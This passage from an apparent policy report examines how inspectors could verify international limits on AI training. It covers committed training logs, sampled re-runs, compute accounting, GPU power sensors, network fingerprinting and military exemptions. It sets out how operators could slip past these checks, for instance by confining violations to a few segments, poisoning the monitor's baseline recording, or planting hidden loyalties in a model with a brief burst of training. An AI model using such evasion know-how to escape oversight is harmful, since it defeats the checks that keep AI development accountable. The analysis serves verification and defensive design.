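3. Behind a real warhead, every detector ends up at about 1,000. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through would produce a reading of 1,150.
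4. The inspector chooses at random which set of loaded detectors goes behind which object. A host that had loaded one set to suit a fake would have a one in two chance of seeing it placed behind the real warhead, where the readings would be wrong.

Repeating the test with new detectors makes cheating harder. A dishonest host would pass five rounds only one time in 32. The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations, and a team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated the principle on arrangements of metal cubes.

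The method works because a warhead cannot change its shape during an inspection. A computer, however, can run one program and report another, so inspectors of a data centre first need reliable evidence of what its chips did. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle show that a computer carried out a given calculation correctly. But *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, finds that such proofs still take too much computation and are too difficult for routine use on large models.

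*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a cheaper arrangement. While the operator trains a model, it gives the inspectors cryptographic hashes of its code, data and intermediate results, which commit it to those exact files. Later, the operator sends the files themselves to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together, and where neither can read the other's data. Machines there confirm that the files match the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

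### Re-running a sample of the training

Inspectors could use the neutral data centre to repeat parts of a training run. The operator would log the training data in the order it was used and regularly save the model's weights. After the operator had committed to the log, the inspectors would pick some of the segments between consecutive saves. For each segment, they would load the weights saved at its start, repeat the logged steps and compare the result with the next save.

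They would not need to repeat everything. Suppose they re-run each segment with a probability of 1 per cent, and an operator has broken the rules in 300 segments, perhaps by training on data that the log doesn't mention. The inspectors miss any one of these segments 99 per cent of the time, but they rarely miss all 300:

probability of catching the violation = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

An operator who could fit the violation into fewer segments would have a much better chance of escaping:

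| Segments with a violation | Chance of catching it at 1 per cent | Chance of catching it at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 30 | 26 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 300 | 95 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a long prohibited training run but can easily miss a brief change. Someone might plant one of the hidden loyalties discussed earlier with a short burst of training near the end. To catch this, inspectors could re-run all of the last few segments and sample the rest.

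The calculation assumes that repeating a bad segment always exposes it. But large systems add up numbers in slightly different orders each time, so even an honest re-run may not reproduce the saved weights exactly. *OVIG* notes that developers can force exact repetition, but this may raise costs or change how they train. If inspectors accept small differences, a cheating developer has some room to hide changes. If they recognised a bad segment only half the time, the 95 per cent chance of detection would fall to 78 per cent.

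### Looking for work that is missing from the log

Re-running cannot catch work that the operator never logged, so inspectors also need to compare the logged work with the total work the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. The log accounts for 6.9 million of them, and the operator says the chips were idle or broken for the rest. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, or 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, the missing 300,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A gap of about 4 per cent in the log could therefore hide prohibited further training of an existing model,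 but not a prohibited training run from scratch.

Power measurements could help to show whether the chips were really idle. In November 2026 *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported a test in which a sensor measured the electric current flowing into a chip. The researchers taught a detection program to recognise idling and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The program then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which the chip was training a model instead, including when the researchers used five methods to disguise the training. It caught all 188 attempts to alternate hidden training with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

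Scher and Thiergart thought that power readings would probably not be enough to catch a well-resourced state unless inspectors could also see the code temporarily. The new result suggests they were somewhat too pessimistic, but the test covered only 23.4 hours of recordings and produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had its own monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings or respond only to repeated alarms.

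A more serious weakness is that the program learns from a recording of supposedly permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the program may not raise an alarm when similar training happens later. Inspectors would have to control the first recording closely, for example by choosing which programs the operator runs.

### Monitoring the network

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that intercepts every such connection and gives the inspectors hashes of the traffic. The operator could confirm that the device sends only hashes, and the inspectors could later check that the files they receive match what crossed the cable.

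A device at the boundary is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret training out unnoticed, but it cannot directly stop the training itself. That protection might be enough at a commercial data centre, where a developer wants to sell access to its model. But an army could use a model inside the guarded building where it was trained, or an officer could carry it out on a disk. The paper suggests adding devices to the internal network that could record the data chips exchange as they work.

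A simpler method would limit what the network can carry. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model sends and receives mostly short pieces of text. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 but connect each group to the rest by a slow link. They would have to make sure that nobody added more cables between the groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising because the groups could still run finished models but could not efficiently do a large training run together, and the inspectors would not need to see any code.

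### How soon these checks could work

The Oxford report, the MIRI report and the "six layers" report by Baker and colleagues all conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large data centres, but they differ in emphasis.

| Report | Available first | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Satellites, intelligence and arrangements that rely on staff | Rules on data-centre computing: not verifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort |
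| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | Physical inspections, at once | One device added to existing chips: under two years. Most other methods: years of research |
| Baker and colleagues ("six layers") | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Checks built into chips, network devices and power sensors: states could evade them until research makes substantial progress |

The six layers are the methods in the last row of the table, and Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide largely independent evidence. They expect security features built into chips to give the most precise checks in the long run. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding new features like these, because chip designs are closely guarded and nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices made with older technology, which they think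 engineers might design, build and install in as little as several months of focused work.

The reports also differ on how far to trust human sources. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective such sources would be, and that this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on these sources alone. The Soviet and Iraqi cases support the more cautious views, since Pasechnik gave a true account of the Soviet programme but Curveball gave a false one of Iraq's.

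The agreement among the three reports is less reassuring because they share some authors. Aaron Scher contributed to both the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford and "six layers" reports. The timelines are also conditional. The five years of serious effort would begin only once governments started the work, which includes paying for equipment, testing it against skilled attackers and agreeing on where to put a neutral data centre. The 2026 experiments are useful progress on parts of the problem, but a sensor tested for a day is still far from an inspection system that both China and the United States would trust.

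### What a military exemption would leave out

Governments have already excluded defence from the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, and they would probably ask for a similar exemption in an agreement on compute. The reports differ in how fully they address this possibility.

Harack and colleagues address the problem most directly. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a future treaty might have to cover that work, so any check has to preserve secrecy. One of their ideas is to put servers in containers, which inspectors would examine and keep monitoring while the military moved them to undisclosed locations. They list this as a subject that still needs research. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could later enter the data centres without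 seeing that equipment.

Scher and Thiergart assume that states will take part in the major AI projects and that a well-resourced state is the most likely to cheat. Their plan therefore has to work against governments as well as companies. But it relies on physical access to make up for technology that does not yet exist, and a government would be least willing to grant that access at a classified data centre.

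Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods could check, and they too want methods that work against a state determined to hide a violation. However, they deal only with the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and an army could run a targeting model on far fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, so no large site could be exempt. They also set aside legal and political objections, and a demand for a military exemption would be one of the most likely.

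Even one exempt facility could defeat an agreement. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. It would reach the limit of 10²⁷ set in two other proposals in about 290 days. Inspectors could know where the facility was without knowing whether the cluster had reached either limit.

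An exemption could also make the chip accounts unreliable for everyone else. If a defence ministry never had to report how many chips it held, it could explain any missing shipment by saying the chips were at a military base. Inspectors would at least need to count the chips entering and leaving exempt sites.

A cap on the number of exempt chips would help more, but the right number depends heavily on how much computation the rule allows. One H100 working for a year does about 1.3 × 10²² operations. If exempt chips had to stay within 10²⁴ operations a year in total, the parties could allow only about 80 of them, hardly enough to run a modern army's AI. With a limit of 10²⁷, they could allow about 80,000. A state might accept the larger cap, along with limits on the speed of links between groups of chips, without letting inspectors see any of its work. This would give its rivals some assurance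 that it was not training a new frontier model at those sites, but no assurance about how it used its existing models.

Weapons would remain largely outside these checks. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work, because drones are mobile, secret and much harder to monitor than buildings.

### Why the purpose usually stays hidden

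If every method in this section worked, inspectors might confirm that a data centre had trained one model on a particular set of 40 million vehicle photographs, with a known number of operations. The owner might still want the model to manage traffic, find survivors after an earthquake or guide missiles. Tests of the data in the neutral data centre could narrow down these possibilities. Labels for types of tank, for example, would make traffic management unlikely.

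A general-purpose model offers fewer clues, because its developer trains it on much the same text whether the customer is a bank or an air force. Baker and colleagues also point out that checking compliance with a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule achieves its purpose. For example, a state could keep every training run below an agreed limit and still use the resulting models to rank its critics.

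Inspectors could learn much more about what people want from a model by reading the requests they send it than by checking how it was trained. Inspectors who had re-run every step of Claude's training would still not know whether it had played a part in the Minab strike, but they might find out from a complete record of what officers had asked it that day. A neutral data centre could in principle search such records for prohibited uses and release only a yes or a no. But the records would contain a country's current targets and war plans, and few defence ministries would send those to a building they shared with a rival.
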